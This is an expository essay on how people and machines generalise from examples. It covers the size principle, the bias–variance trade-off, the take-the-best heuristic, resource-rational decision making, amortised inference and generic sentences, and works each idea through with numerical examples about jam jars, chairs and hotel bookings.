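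Suppose a guest is staying in a friend's flat, where a cupboard holds 100 jars, ten of them jam. The friend points to a jar of jam as an example of what the guest may eat. Suppose the guest considers only two hypotheses, that she may have only the jams or that she may have everything, and thinks them equally likely. The friend had a 1 in 10 chance of picking that particular jar if only the jams are allowed, and a 1 in 100 chance if everything is. The example therefore favours "the jams" by 10 to 1, and each further jam the friend points to multiplies the odds by ten.

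| Examples so far, all jam | Odds of "the jams" against "everything" | Probability that the honey is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |

(This allows the friend to point to the same jar twice. If she never repeats herself, the odds after three jams are about 1,350 to 1.)

This is called the size principle. Among hypotheses that fit the examples, those that cover fewer things deserve more weight. If everything were allowed, it would be quite a coincidence for all three examples to be jam. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, point out that the principle is an assumption added to Shepard's account. They developed a more direct test of it and found support across varied datasets.

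The size principle explains why more examples can make people generalise less. Each extra jam among the examples makes the honey less acceptable, whereas it would make the honey slightly more acceptable if learners just added up a new thing's similarity to each example. More varied examples make people generalise more. If the friend's second example is mustard, the friend can't have meant only the jams, so the guest can have the honey.

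The prior also matters. If the guest knows the friend is generous, the guest might start out thinking "everything" 50 times as likely as "the jams". One jam would reduce the odds to 5 to 1, and a second would put "the jams" ahead by 2 to 1.

All these figures assume that the friend chose her examples from the allowed jars. Suppose instead that the guest took out three jars that happened to be jam and asked about each one. Both hypotheses predict that the friend would say yes every time, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The walker likewise chose the berry without knowing that it was poisonous, and Shepard's derivation assumes that examples are chosen in this way. Many everyday expectations probably come from both kinds of example, since people discover some things by trying them and learn others from examples that someone chose for them.

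The hypotheses don't have to be regions on a map. Suppose the council has just emptied the bin at number 12. A householder who thinks the lorry serves both sides of the street at once will expect it at number 13 next, while one who thinks it does the even side first will expect it at number 14. They have seen the same example but disagree about which house is "closest" to it.

### Why a crude rule can predict better

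Weighing every hypothesis takes effort, which is one reason to use a simpler method. A simpler method would still have an advantage if thinking took no effort, because a method with many adjustable parts can fit the accidents of a small sample along with the real pattern, and the accidents won't recur in new cases.

Statisticians describe this problem with two quantities. Imagine drawing many samples of the same size and making a prediction from each. Bias, in this technical sense, is the difference between the average of those predictions and the true value. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from sample to sample. If $f$ is the true value, $\hat f$ the prediction, and $y$ a new observation that differs from $f$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

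$$E\left[(y - \hat f)^2\right] = \left(f - E[\hat f]\right)^2 + E\left[(\hat f - E[\hat f])^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

The terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. No method can reduce the noise, but a method can reduce the variance by allowing some bias.

Suppose two workshops make chairs. The first workshop's chairs break under an average load of 200 kg and the second's under 220 kg, with a standard deviation of 40 kg within each workshop. A tester who doesn't know the averages breaks a few chairs from each workshop and tries to predict the load that will break the next one. The thorough method is to calculate a separate average for each workshop, and the crude method is to use one average for all the chairs. The single average is off by 10 kg for each workshop even in the long run, so its squared bias is 100, but it uses twice as many chairs as each separate average,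 which halves its variance.

| Chairs tested from each workshop | Separate averages: squared bias + variance | One shared average: squared bias + variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 + 400 = 400 | 100 + 200 = 300 |
| 8 | 0 + 200 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| 40 | 0 + 40 = 40 | 100 + 20 = 120 |

(The noise adds 1,600 to every total.) With four chairs from each workshop, the tester does better by ignoring a real difference, because she can't measure it accurately enough to benefit from it. With 40 from each, she should take it into account.

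### Take-the-best

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that people often do well by ignoring information in this way. Their best-known example is take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things is larger, older or otherwise ranks higher. It uses cues that each object either has or lacks, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. To decide which of two cities has more people, a person following the heuristic would do this:

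1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that one city has and the other lacks.
3. Choose the city that has it, and ignore all the remaining cues.

A cue's validity is the share of its verdicts that are correct:

$$v = \frac{\text{correct inferences using the cue}}{\text{possible inferences using the cue}}$$

Suppose that in each of 50 pairs of cities, only one city has a top football team, and that in 40 of the pairs the city with the team is the larger one. Having a team is then a cue to size with a validity of 0.8. Now suppose the person compares two other cities. Being a national capital is the most valid cue, but neither city is one, and only the first has a football team. She chooses the first city and stops there, even if the second has a university and a trade fair and the first has neither. Someone who counted the cues in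 favour of each city, a heuristic known as tallying, would have chosen the second.

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe how Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared both heuristics with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the weights that best fit a data set. They used 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, including ten from a regression textbook. One task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

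On average, regression fitted the first half best and predicted the second half worst. Take-the-best made the most accurate predictions, with tallying in between. Take-the-best also looked up only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of decision researchers to guess how take-the-best would compare with regression, experienced theorists consistently expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody expected it to do better.

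Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, connect results like these with the trade-off between bias and variance. Regression estimates all its weights together to account for overlap between cues, and in a small sample many of those estimates will be poor. Take-the-best considers each cue separately and uses only the order of their validities. A different sample can change its decisions only by changing that order, so the heuristic has less variance. The drawback is that it ignores whatever the other cues would have added.

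### Where the advantage ends

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method predicts best in every possible world, so Gigerenzer and Brighton ask which environments suit which heuristic rather than whether heuristics are rational in general. They call a good match between heuristic and environment "ecological rationality".

Take-the-best suits problems in which each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Suppose the correct weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other three together, since 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the second outweighs the two below it. Take-the-best then always agrees with someone who adds up all the weights correctly, so it loses nothing by stopping early. If the four weights are equal, it follows the first cue even when the other three all point the opposite way, so tallying is the better heuristic. According to early research that Gigerenzer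 and Brighton cite, tallying did well against regression when the cues overlapped, when even the best weights explained no more than half of the variation, and when there were at most ten objects for every cue. These conditions are common enough, but someone with thousands of cases may not meet the last one.

A more serious objection is that ordinary regression is too weak a comparison. Statisticians have long known that it overfits small samples, and they often use "regularised" versions, which pull uncertain estimates towards zero or towards each other. The tester of chairs could do the same by moving each workshop's estimate only halfway from the shared average to its own. The squared bias would be 25, and the totals for 4, 8 and 40 chairs would be 275, 150 and 50. That is better than both of her earlier methods for the two smaller samples, and only slightly worse than separate averages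 for the largest. In this example, when the sample is small, giving a doubtful difference less weight works better than ignoring it.

This weakens the claim that ignoring information makes heuristics accurate, since a full model with the right amount of regularisation can get the same benefit. But someone still has to choose that amount. The tester's halfway rule worked because the difference between the workshops was about the right size for it, which she couldn't have known. She could use spare data to choose a better setting, but with four chairs from each workshop she has none. Take-the-best has no such setting, and a person can apply it without a calculator. As an account of how people think, it only needs to be accurate enough and to describe what people actually do, even if some statistical methods beat it.

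### Not knowing how far to trust the cues

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that even a reasoner with unlimited time should sometimes stop after a few cues when she is unsure how reliable her evidence is in general. In Bogdan's model, a single unknown number scales the reliability of all her evidence. She learns something about the world from each new cue, but also becomes more committed to a view about that number. The model's measure of success, which comes from active inference, a theory in neuroscience, penalizes this growing commitment. The first cues are worth the penalty because they are the most informative. Later ones add less and less, so if she is uncertain enough about reliability, she should eventually stop. Bogdan proves that under a further condition she will make exactly the same choices as someone using take-the-best.

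The result is narrower in the simplest version of the model, where all cues are yes-or-no. Bogdan tried 1,875 combinations of settings, and stopping after exactly one cue was strictly best in only 40. In most of those, the first cue was almost perfect and the others were little better than chance. The first cue then supplies at least 99% of the available information, so a person who stops there loses almost nothing, whichever theory is right. Bogdan finds that stopping after one cue is best in a wider range of cases when the model uses continuous quantities.

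The argument succeeds only if commitment should be penalised. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule and cares only about being right can't expect to do worse by looking at a free cue, because she can give it very little weight if she doubts it. Bogdan accepts that uncertainty about reliability leads to heuristics only when this penalty is added. Someone who sees no reason to penalise commitment can therefore accept the proof and still use all the cues. The trade-off between bias and variance is a less controversial reason to be careful with cues, since it requires only that people estimate the cues' weights from limited data.

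Bogdan also tested a prediction of the theory on seven language models, treating steps of written reasoning as cues. The models answered 45 questions with different amounts of reasoning, from none to an unlimited amount, and produced 7,875 answers in all. On questions with deep uncertainty, such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by about 17 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 26). It caused no such drop on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the capable medium-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. The theory predicted the drop in advance, but other explanations are possible. A step of reasoning may repeat or muddle earlier steps instead of adding new evidence, and what counts as an accurate answer to an open-ended dilemma is debatable.

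### What a neural network assumes

A neural network has no list of hypotheses with prior probabilities, so its assumptions must be elsewhere. They are easiest to find in a small network from 1990, described in Shepard and Kannappan's *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. It had 20 input units, one for each of 20 stimuli along a scale, such as tones of different pitch. Above these were layers of "hidden" units, each of which responded to a range of neighbouring tones. Units in higher layers had wider ranges and weaker connections. After the researchers trained the network on one tone, its response to the others fell exponentially with distance, as Shepard's law predicts.

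This happened because the researchers had built Shepard's assumptions into the network. Each hidden unit represented a region that a kind might occupy, and the strength of its connections represented that region's prior probability. Training on earlier tasks could also change the assumptions the network brought to a new one. The researchers taught it ten responses in succession, all with the same boundary between the tones that earned a reward and those that didn't. When it then learned a new response to a single tone, it generalised less across the old boundary.

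Developers of modern networks rarely write in their assumptions so directly. Some assumptions come from the network's design. A convolutional network, a type often used for images, applies the same small detectors to every part of a picture, which builds in the assumption that a chair on the left looks like a chair on the right. Others come from training. Many developers use "weight decay", which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the examples support it. This works like the tester's halfway rule, and is equivalent to a prior that makes small weights more probable than large ones. When a user gives a language model three examples in a prompt, its weights stay fixed, so what it learned in training serves as the prior.

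Language models have kept improving as they have grown, although the trade-off between bias and variance suggests that very large networks should generalise badly. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) sets out the usual expectation that error on new cases should fall and then rise again as networks grow, because a network with too few weights (adjustable numbers) can't capture the pattern and one with too many overfits. The notes also report that language models' performance follows a power law in the number of weights, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. More data reduces variance, which explains part of the improvement. But networks large enough to memorise all their training examples can also predict new ones well, so the number of weights must be a poor guide to how strongly a network is biased towards some patterns over others.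 A network's design and training procedure can rule out, or at least discourage, most of the patterns it could represent.

A network doesn't have to generalise along the same curve as a person. *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022) reports that a convolutional network's generalisation curves tended to be straight lines, whereas those of living things bend. In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a small network they trained without specifying how far it should generalise. The network developed its own limit, a distance beyond which it no longer registered similarity, and its results closely followed the theoretical curves for similarity that declines in a straight line.

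Nurisso and colleagues wanted to know what wide generalisation costs. In the simplest version of their theory, a system treats two things as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other and as unrelated otherwise. Let $b$ be the share of all possible things that are within that distance of a given one. The system sees two items and then a third, and has to pick whichever of the two is closer to the third. It succeeds if exactly one of them is within range and has to guess otherwise, so (if things are spread evenly) its probability of being right is

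$$p_S = \frac{1}{2} + b - b^2$$

In a second task, the third item is identical to one of the first two, and the system has to say which. It now has to guess only if the other item is also within range, which gives

$$p_I = 1 - \frac{b}{2}$$

A system with a very small range identifies items perfectly but does no better than chance at judging which is closer. Widening the range to half of all things raises its accuracy at judging closeness to 75%, the best it can do, but lowers its accuracy at identifying items to 75%. Widening the range further makes both worse.

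The trade-off exists only because the system measures similarity imprecisely. With perfect precision, it could be right every time on both tasks. Nurisso and colleagues found the same limits in a convolutional network and in recent models that handle both images and text, and they suggest that brains have them too. The trade-off gets worse quickly as the number of items grows. A system with the best range for judging closeness between two items would identify the right item out of eight only about 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

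## When examining a case costs more than it is worth

Someone who has learned that chairs hold people could still check each one before sitting on it. Few people do, and the usual defence of them is an argument from cognitive economy. Thinking about a case has a cost. Most cases are ordinary, and the default is right in ordinary cases. When it is wrong, the error is usually cheap. So a person who follows the default does better on average than one who examines every case. (This would hold even if simple rules never predicted better than complicated ones.)

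### Testing the premises

The time and attention a person spends on one decision are not available for the next, which Lieder and Griffiths (2020) treat as an opportunity cost in *Resource-rational analysis*. The world also changes while a person thinks. In an example from an essay on Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

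A faster thinker would spend less time on each case, but no realistic speed would make that time negligible. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision maker who knows exactly how her evidence comes about. For example, a regulator may know how a drug's safety, the design of a trial and the laboratory's procedures together produce a test result. Assuming P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture in computer science, Liu proves that no efficient algorithm can choose the best action for every such process, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even with only two possible test results. But this is a worst-case result, and a cracked chair leg is much easier to interpret. Liu also shows that random sampling is efficient when the number of possible results is limited and the decision maker can accept a nearly optimal choice most of the time.

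The two premises about ordinary cases depend on what "ordinary" means. If an ordinary chair is one that holds people, the default is right about ordinary chairs by definition, and the only substantive claim is that most chairs are ordinary. If an ordinary chair is one that looks normal, the default can be wrong about it, because a crack may be hidden inside. Either way, the visitor needs to know how often chairs like this one collapse in places like this one. Chairs hardly ever collapse in a friend's kitchen, but they might do so quite often in a repair shop, since most of the chairs there have something wrong with them.

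*The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior* (Chater and Oaksford, 2000) gives a general reason to think that everyday expectations are mostly right. People notice failures of reasoning because reasoning usually succeeds, and with so little effort that people call it common sense. Artificial intelligence researchers discovered how difficult common sense was only when they tried to formalise it. This is decent evidence about daily life as a whole, but little evidence about any particular default. People also miss some of their failures. For example, a driver who always takes the usual road may never learn that another is quicker.

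Many errors do little harm, but the amount of harm varies enormously. Lieder and Griffiths note that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is much worse than confusing two edible ones. Even if nearly all errors are minor, a few very harmful ones could outweigh everything the default saves. The argument therefore doesn't work as it stands, and it needs numbers in place of "most" and "usually".

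### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is how much a person can expect it to improve her decision, minus what the thinking costs. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, define it in this way, and in symbols it is

$$VOC = E[U_{\text{after}}] - U_{\text{now}} - C$$

Here $U_{\text{now}}$ is the expected value of the choice she would make without further thought, $E[U_{\text{after}}]$ is the expected value of the choice she would make after thinking further, and $C$ is the cost. The formula also covers looking, so we can apply it to the visitor and her chair.

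Suppose she can inspect the chair in 20 seconds and will always find a fault if there is one. A fall would be as bad for her as losing 7,200 seconds, or two hours. If the chance of a collapse is $p$, sitting down without looking is as bad, on average, as losing $7{,}200p$ seconds, while inspecting first takes 20. Inspecting is therefore worth $7{,}200p - 20$ seconds to her, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $20/7{,}200$, or 1 in 360.

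| Chair | Chance of collapse | Average loss avoided | Cost of inspecting | Value of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kitchen chair | 1 in 10,000 | 0.72 s | 20 s | −19.28 s |
| Break-even case | 1 in 360 | 20 s | 20 s | 0 s |
| Cracked chair | 1 in 20 | 360 s | 20 s | +340 s |

She should sit on the kitchen chair without inspecting it, but inspect the cracked one. The table leaves out the trouble of fetching another chair from the attic if the kitchen chair is faulty, but she would rarely have to do that. She doesn't need a precise estimate, because a chance of 1 in 5,000 leads to the same decision as 1 in 10,000. A default can therefore do without a number, at least when the true chance is far from the break-even point.

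Real inspections are less reliable. If an inspection finds only a share $d$ of faults, and a fall costs $L$, it is worth doing when

$$p > \frac{C}{d\,L}$$

The visitor can also glance at the chair instead of trusting it completely or turning it upside down. A one-second glance that finds 30% of faults is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is above 1 in 2,160, and it is a better choice than the full inspection until the chance reaches about 1 in 265.

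Some thinking is worthless, however little effort it takes, because it can't change what the person does. If the visitor would sit on the chair whether it was beech or oak, working out which it is doesn't help her decide whether to sit.

Some steps in thinking are valuable only as part of a series. The visitor learns nothing from turning the chair over until she looks at the joints, so if she valued each step on its own, she would never turn it over. But working out the value of every possible series of steps would be a huge task. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) start from the observation that the value of the information from a step lies between two simpler quantities: the step's value if the person stops right after it, and the value of knowing everything. Their program learns from practice to estimate the value from quantities like these.

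### From Simon to resource rationality

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that no real agent can be as rational as theories of rational choice require. A perfectly rational agent takes the best available action at every instant, but working out which action is best takes time. Simon proposed instead studying bounded rationality, or how agents with limited time, information and computing power can decide well. His best-known suggestion was "satisficing", which means considering options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of a conference, with three stars and breakfast. She books the first room that meets all four conditions without looking at the rest.

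Satisficing leaves open how high to set the standard. According to Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, researchers could calculate the best standard for some problems, but Simon's work did not lead to a general method for designing agents. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed the more general aim of maximising expected utility after taking the costs of deliberation into account. These costs matter because a chess program that is certain to find the right move is useless if it takes $10^{50}$ times too long. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed ways for a program to estimate the value of its individual computations.

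Russell and Subramanian thought even Good's aim was wrong, because finding the best sequence of thoughts for each decision can be harder than the decision itself. They asked instead which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment, and called that program "bounded-optimal". One of their examples was a mail-sorting machine. A bounded-optimal program must exist, because it is by definition the best of the programs the machine could run, but it may be very difficult to find.

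Lieder and Griffiths applied this idea to people and called it resource rationality. In simplified form, the best heuristic for a person is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h}\left\{E[u(\text{result of } h)] - E[\text{cost of } h]\right\}$$

where $h$ ranges over the heuristics that her brain can carry out. The value of a computation concerns whether to do one more piece of thinking, while this formula compares whole procedures. People don't have to solve it themselves. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and development have already found good procedures for most decisions. Nor does the best procedure have to be simple. They point out that thousands of hours of work on astrophysics can be resource-rational for someone who values the knowledge enough.

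When people choose repeatedly between two options with unpredictable rewards, they tend not to settle on the better one. If one option gives a reward 70% of the time, they choose it about 70% of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many times a person should simulate the outcome in her head before choosing, and found that the best number is very small. If acting takes up to three times as long as simulating, a single simulation is best, and it produces this same pattern of choices.

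Suppose each simulation takes one second and picks out the better option 70% of the time. With three simulations, the majority is right about 78% of the time. If acting then takes three seconds, one simulation gives $0.7/4 = 0.175$ correct choices per second and three give $0.784/6 \approx 0.131$, so one is better. If acting takes 100 seconds, the figures are 0.0069 and 0.0076, so three are better. Studies have found that people gradually move towards always choosing the better option as the money at stake increases.

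### Predicting which strategy people use

A theory like this is more convincing if it predicts what people do before anyone has seen them do it. Lieder and Griffiths describe an experiment in which the theory did this, using a game where people choose between bets. In one version, an urn contains balls of several colours in known proportions, and each bet's payoff depends on the colour drawn. The payoffs are hidden in a grid until the player clicks on them, so researchers can see which payoffs she looks at and in what order.

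Suppose 85% of the balls are brown and payoffs range from 1 to 25 cents. Learning a bet's payoff for brown could change its expected value by up to $0.85 \times 24 = 20.4$ cents. Learning the payoff for a colour that makes up 5% of the balls could change the expected value by at most 1.2 cents, which is hardly worth a click.

The researchers gave a computer a model of the game and of the effort needed to gather information, and had it work out which strategies made the best use of a player's effort. For low-stakes games in which one colour was much more common than the others, it found a strategy nobody had described before, which combines satisficing with take-the-best. The player looks only at payoffs for the most common colour and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough (22 cents in their example). In a follow-up experiment, people did use this strategy, specifically in the kinds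 of game where it is the best one.

In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues tested the method much more broadly, with over 2,300 participants and many versions of the game. The method rediscovered both take-the-best and the strategy of multiplying every payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Each was the rational choice in certain environments. Participants adapted their strategies to the game, but they tended to collect too little information and did not always fully use the game's structure.

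People also sometimes gather more evidence than is worth their time. Lieder and Griffiths cite work that found this in quick perceptual judgments, such as which way most of a set of dots is moving. In a study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, although only about 55% of their steps matched the ideal strategy. The theory seems to predict fairly well when people will think more or less, but it is less reliable about exactly how much they will think.

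Lieder and Griffiths concluded in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017) that people gradually learn to use fallible heuristics more rationally. A participant's first few choices in an unfamiliar game may therefore be a poor guide to how she would play after practice.

### Paying once for many answers

The visitor can skip inspecting the chair partly because she and other people have already done a lot of work checking chairs. Amortised inference means working out an answer that takes a lot of work once, then storing and reusing it. The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is in use.

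A furniture dealer might need 20 seconds to inspect a chair. If she first spends 600 seconds studying what sound joints look like, she can judge each chair just as accurately in one second. Judging $n$ chairs then takes $600 + n$ seconds in total, compared with $20n$ without studying. Studying saves time overall only if she judges at least 32 chairs, so it would be a waste of time for someone who buys four dining chairs and never looks at another.

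People seem to reuse their conclusions in this way. Lieder and Griffiths cite research by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues in which people remembered a hypothesis they had formed and used it to answer related questions. This saves effort but can also spread mistakes. A host who wrongly guesses that ten of her guests will bring partners may hire the wrong number of chairs and then order the wrong amount of food, because she reuses the guess instead of going back to the guest list. People also save effort through habits, by repeating actions that worked before. In one study Lieder and Griffiths cite, people combined habits with planning according to how much time they had.

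Training a neural network can amortise calculations too. Suppose an engineer has a program that calculates the load at which a chair will break by simulating the stress on every joint, and each simulation takes an hour. She runs it on 10,000 designs and trains a network to predict the results from photographs. If $x_i$ is the photograph of design $i$, $y_i$ the load from the simulation and $\hat y_w(x_i)$ the network's prediction with weights $w$, training looks for the weights that minimise the average squared error:

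$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat y_w(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

This takes a lot of computation, but the network can then judge a new photograph in a fraction of a second. Statisticians use the same approach when applying Bayes' rule directly would take too long. The network uses a single set of weights, shaped by the results of all 10,000 simulations, rather than looking up a stored answer as the host does. It can also apply those weights to chairs that were not in the simulations.

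By using the network, the engineer gives up the calculation itself. Suppose every chair in the training photographs was wooden, and someone shows the network a cardboard chair painted to look like wood. The simulation would give the right load if the engineer entered the strength of cardboard. The network can't take that strength into account, so it gives roughly the answer for a wooden chair. If the factory switches to a weaker glue, the network will make the same kind of error with every new chair, overestimating its strength until the engineer runs more simulations and retrains the network.

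Language models combine the two approaches. Training provides them with many quick answers, and extended thinking allows them to do more work on a particular question. Oh and Gobet describe a method by Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues (2024) that trains a model to decide how much reasoning a question deserves. The reward for a piece of reasoning $z$ is

$$R = \log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(y \mid x) - \gamma\,l(z)$$

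where $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer, $l(z)$ the length of the reasoning in tokens (words or fragments of words) and $\gamma$ the price per token. This is the value of a computation in another form. Suppose the price is 0.005, so that 100 tokens cost 0.5. If they raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the reward is about 0.89. If they raise it from 95% to 99%, the gain is only 0.04 and the reward is about −0.46. Models trained in this way learned to write shorter reasoning for easier problems and longer reasoning for harder ones.

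The value of thinking also depends on how well the thinker does it. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that language models that started with a poor approach lost nearly 20% in performance and seldom recovered by checking their work. In Bogdan's experiment, longer reasoning worsened answers to deeply uncertain questions. In such cases, more thinking can do more harm than good, even without counting the time and effort it takes.

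### Deciding whether to think

An obvious objection is that deciding whether to think also takes thought. If the visitor spends five seconds considering whether to inspect an ordinary kitchen chair, she loses more time than the 0.72 seconds a perfect inspection would save her on average. Deciding whether to spend those five seconds would take still more time.

Thorstad illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. A person deciding how much to save could first decide how to make that decision, for instance by calculating or by asking a friend. Before that, she could decide how to choose between those methods, and so on without end. The philosopher Jon Elster answered that at some point she should settle for what is good enough and act. Thorstad replies that this doesn't stop the regress, because the person can also deliberate about what counts as good enough.

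Russell and Subramanian's answer is to evaluate the whole program instead of each decision. The visitor can follow the rule "sit down unless something looks wrong" without calculating anything. She can learn the rule from experience or other people's advice, and the effort of learning it is spread over every chair she sits on. Callaway and colleagues provide some evidence that this can work for machines. Their program learned in advance how to choose its computations, performed close to the optimum on three kinds of problem, and was still useful in an emergency management scenario even when they counted the time it spent choosing.

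Thorstad's own solution is to treat these as separate problems, so that how much to save and how to decide can each have a good answer even if nobody has solved the whole series. People probably face only the first few problems, since they can't really deliberate about deliberating about deliberating. They may also decide how to think largely through feelings, such as a sense that a problem is difficult, which don't require further calculation.

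These answers show that a person can act sensibly without completing an infinite series of decisions, but not that the rule she has learned is a good one. A rule that works in ordinary kitchens could fail if she took a job in a furniture repair shop, and she might fall several times before she changed it. Lieder and Griffiths accept that even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink.

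### Could any behaviour count as rational?

Another objection is that a theorist can make almost any behaviour look rational by deciding afterwards how much the person minds each outcome. Inspecting every kitchen chair, when only 1 in 10,000 collapses, is rational for someone who dreads a fall as much as losing 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. Someone who never inspects even a cracked chair is also rational if she would mind a fall less than losing 400 seconds. If the behaviour is the only evidence for these preferences, they don't explain it.

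Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's paper. (Sims is the psychologist who derived Shepard's curve from limited capacity.) They complained that the theory uses limits on time in one area, on memory in another and on attention in a third, which invites "just-so" stories. They would prefer to use the same limit everywhere, on how much information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that running out of time is different from running out of memory. They also said that researchers should measure the limits independently where possible, and otherwise test a model on behaviour it was not designed to fit.

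That is the right standard, but researchers can't always meet it. Lieder and Griffiths admit that cognitive limits are difficult to measure, which makes their models hard to refute in practice. They describe resource rationality as a method for finding good hypotheses and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The betting experiments are less open to this objection than most of the evidence, because the computer derived the new strategy from the structure of the game and predicted both that people would use it and where. A theorist could still explain away the finding that people gather too little information by saying that clicking is more tiring than anyone had assumed, but she would then need separate evidence for that claim.

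### One decision or many

Skipping an inspection can be the right choice each time and still be a bad policy. Suppose a café chair wears out gradually and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each time someone sits on it, and a collapse would take up about two hours of the customer's time. No customer should spend 20 seconds inspecting it, because that would save them less than a second on average. But if 500 people use the chair in a year, the chance that it will collapse during the year is $1 - 0.9999^{500}$, or nearly 5%. If one 20-second inspection in January would reveal the wear in time, it would save the customers about 350 seconds on average, so the owner should inspect the chair.

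Conversely, a good policy can lead to a bad choice. Thorstad's hotel guest may pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles from the conference, then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that when deliberation is not worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Simon avoided the paradox by calling behaviour rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad finds this too generous, since the guest would probably change her booking if someone pointed out the better room. In Thorstad's view, she chose a rational way to decide that led to an irrational booking.

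Lieder and Griffiths make a similar distinction in reply to Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who had cited everyday mistakes as evidence against the theory. A heuristic can be resource-rational if it does well on average over the situations a person meets, so a few mistakes don't show that it is a bad one. This is correct, but a few successes aren't enough to justify a heuristic either. To judge the visitor's policy of sitting down without looking, a critic would need to know how many chairs she uses over the years, how many collapse, and how much time she would have spent checking them.

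## Whether defaults track what is common or what is characteristic

People accept some general claims that are true of only a minority of a kind's members and don't accept others that are true of most, which suggests that default expectations don't simply record how common things are. Most English speakers agree that ducks lay eggs, although males and immature or infertile females don't. They agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only about 1% of ticks do, as the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out. They don't agree that books are paperbacks, although over 80% are.

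These claims are generic sentences, which generalize without a word for quantity and tolerate exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that "most ravens are black" can answer the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" cannot.

Generic sentences such as "birds fly" seem to express default expectations. Someone who believes that birds fly will expect the next bird she sees to fly, and she will keep the belief after seeing a penguin. The generic sentences people accept may therefore reveal their defaults, but that link needs separate evidence, because a hiker can agree that ticks carry Lyme disease without expecting the tick on her sleeve to carry it.

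No cut-off for prevalence can explain why people accept "ducks lay eggs" but tend to reject "ducks are female". Every duck that lays eggs is female, and some females don't lay, so more ducks are female than lay eggs. Any cut-off low enough to allow the first statement would also allow the second.

### Leslie's theory

Leslie argues that generic sentences express the mind's basic way of generalising, which children have before they can talk about it. Understanding "all" and "some" requires more sophisticated thinking, because the listener has to suppress this basic way of generalising and consider how many members have the property. Leslie compares this to a chicken's brain, which normally restrains the running that the spinal column can produce on its own, as headless chickens show.

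Defaults depend on more than how common a property is. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, call a property "characteristic" if it results from the nature of the kind. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks because it is how they reproduce, even though only a minority of ducks do it. Other properties matter because they are "striking", which usually means dangerous.

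Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, summarise the rest of the theory, which depends on what the exceptions are like. Some exceptions merely lack the property, while others have a rival property instead. The rules are then:

1. If the property is characteristic or striking, the generic is true as long as some members have it and the others merely lack it.
2. If the property is neither, almost all members must have it.

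"Ducks lay eggs" is true by the first rule because male ducks merely fail to lay eggs and have no other method of producing young. "Ducks are female" fails because male ducks have a rival property, being male. "Books are paperbacks" fails for the same reason, since hardbacks have a rival kind of cover. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true because the disease is dangerous and ticks without it just lack it. "Barns are red" has to meet the second rule, because nothing about being a barn requires red paint.

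Leslie and others have supported the theory with evidence from languages, children and memory. No known language has a word used only to mark a sentence as generic, in the way that "all" marks a universal claim. English speakers leave out the word for quantity. This would make sense if listeners understood a generic when nothing told them to generalise in another way.

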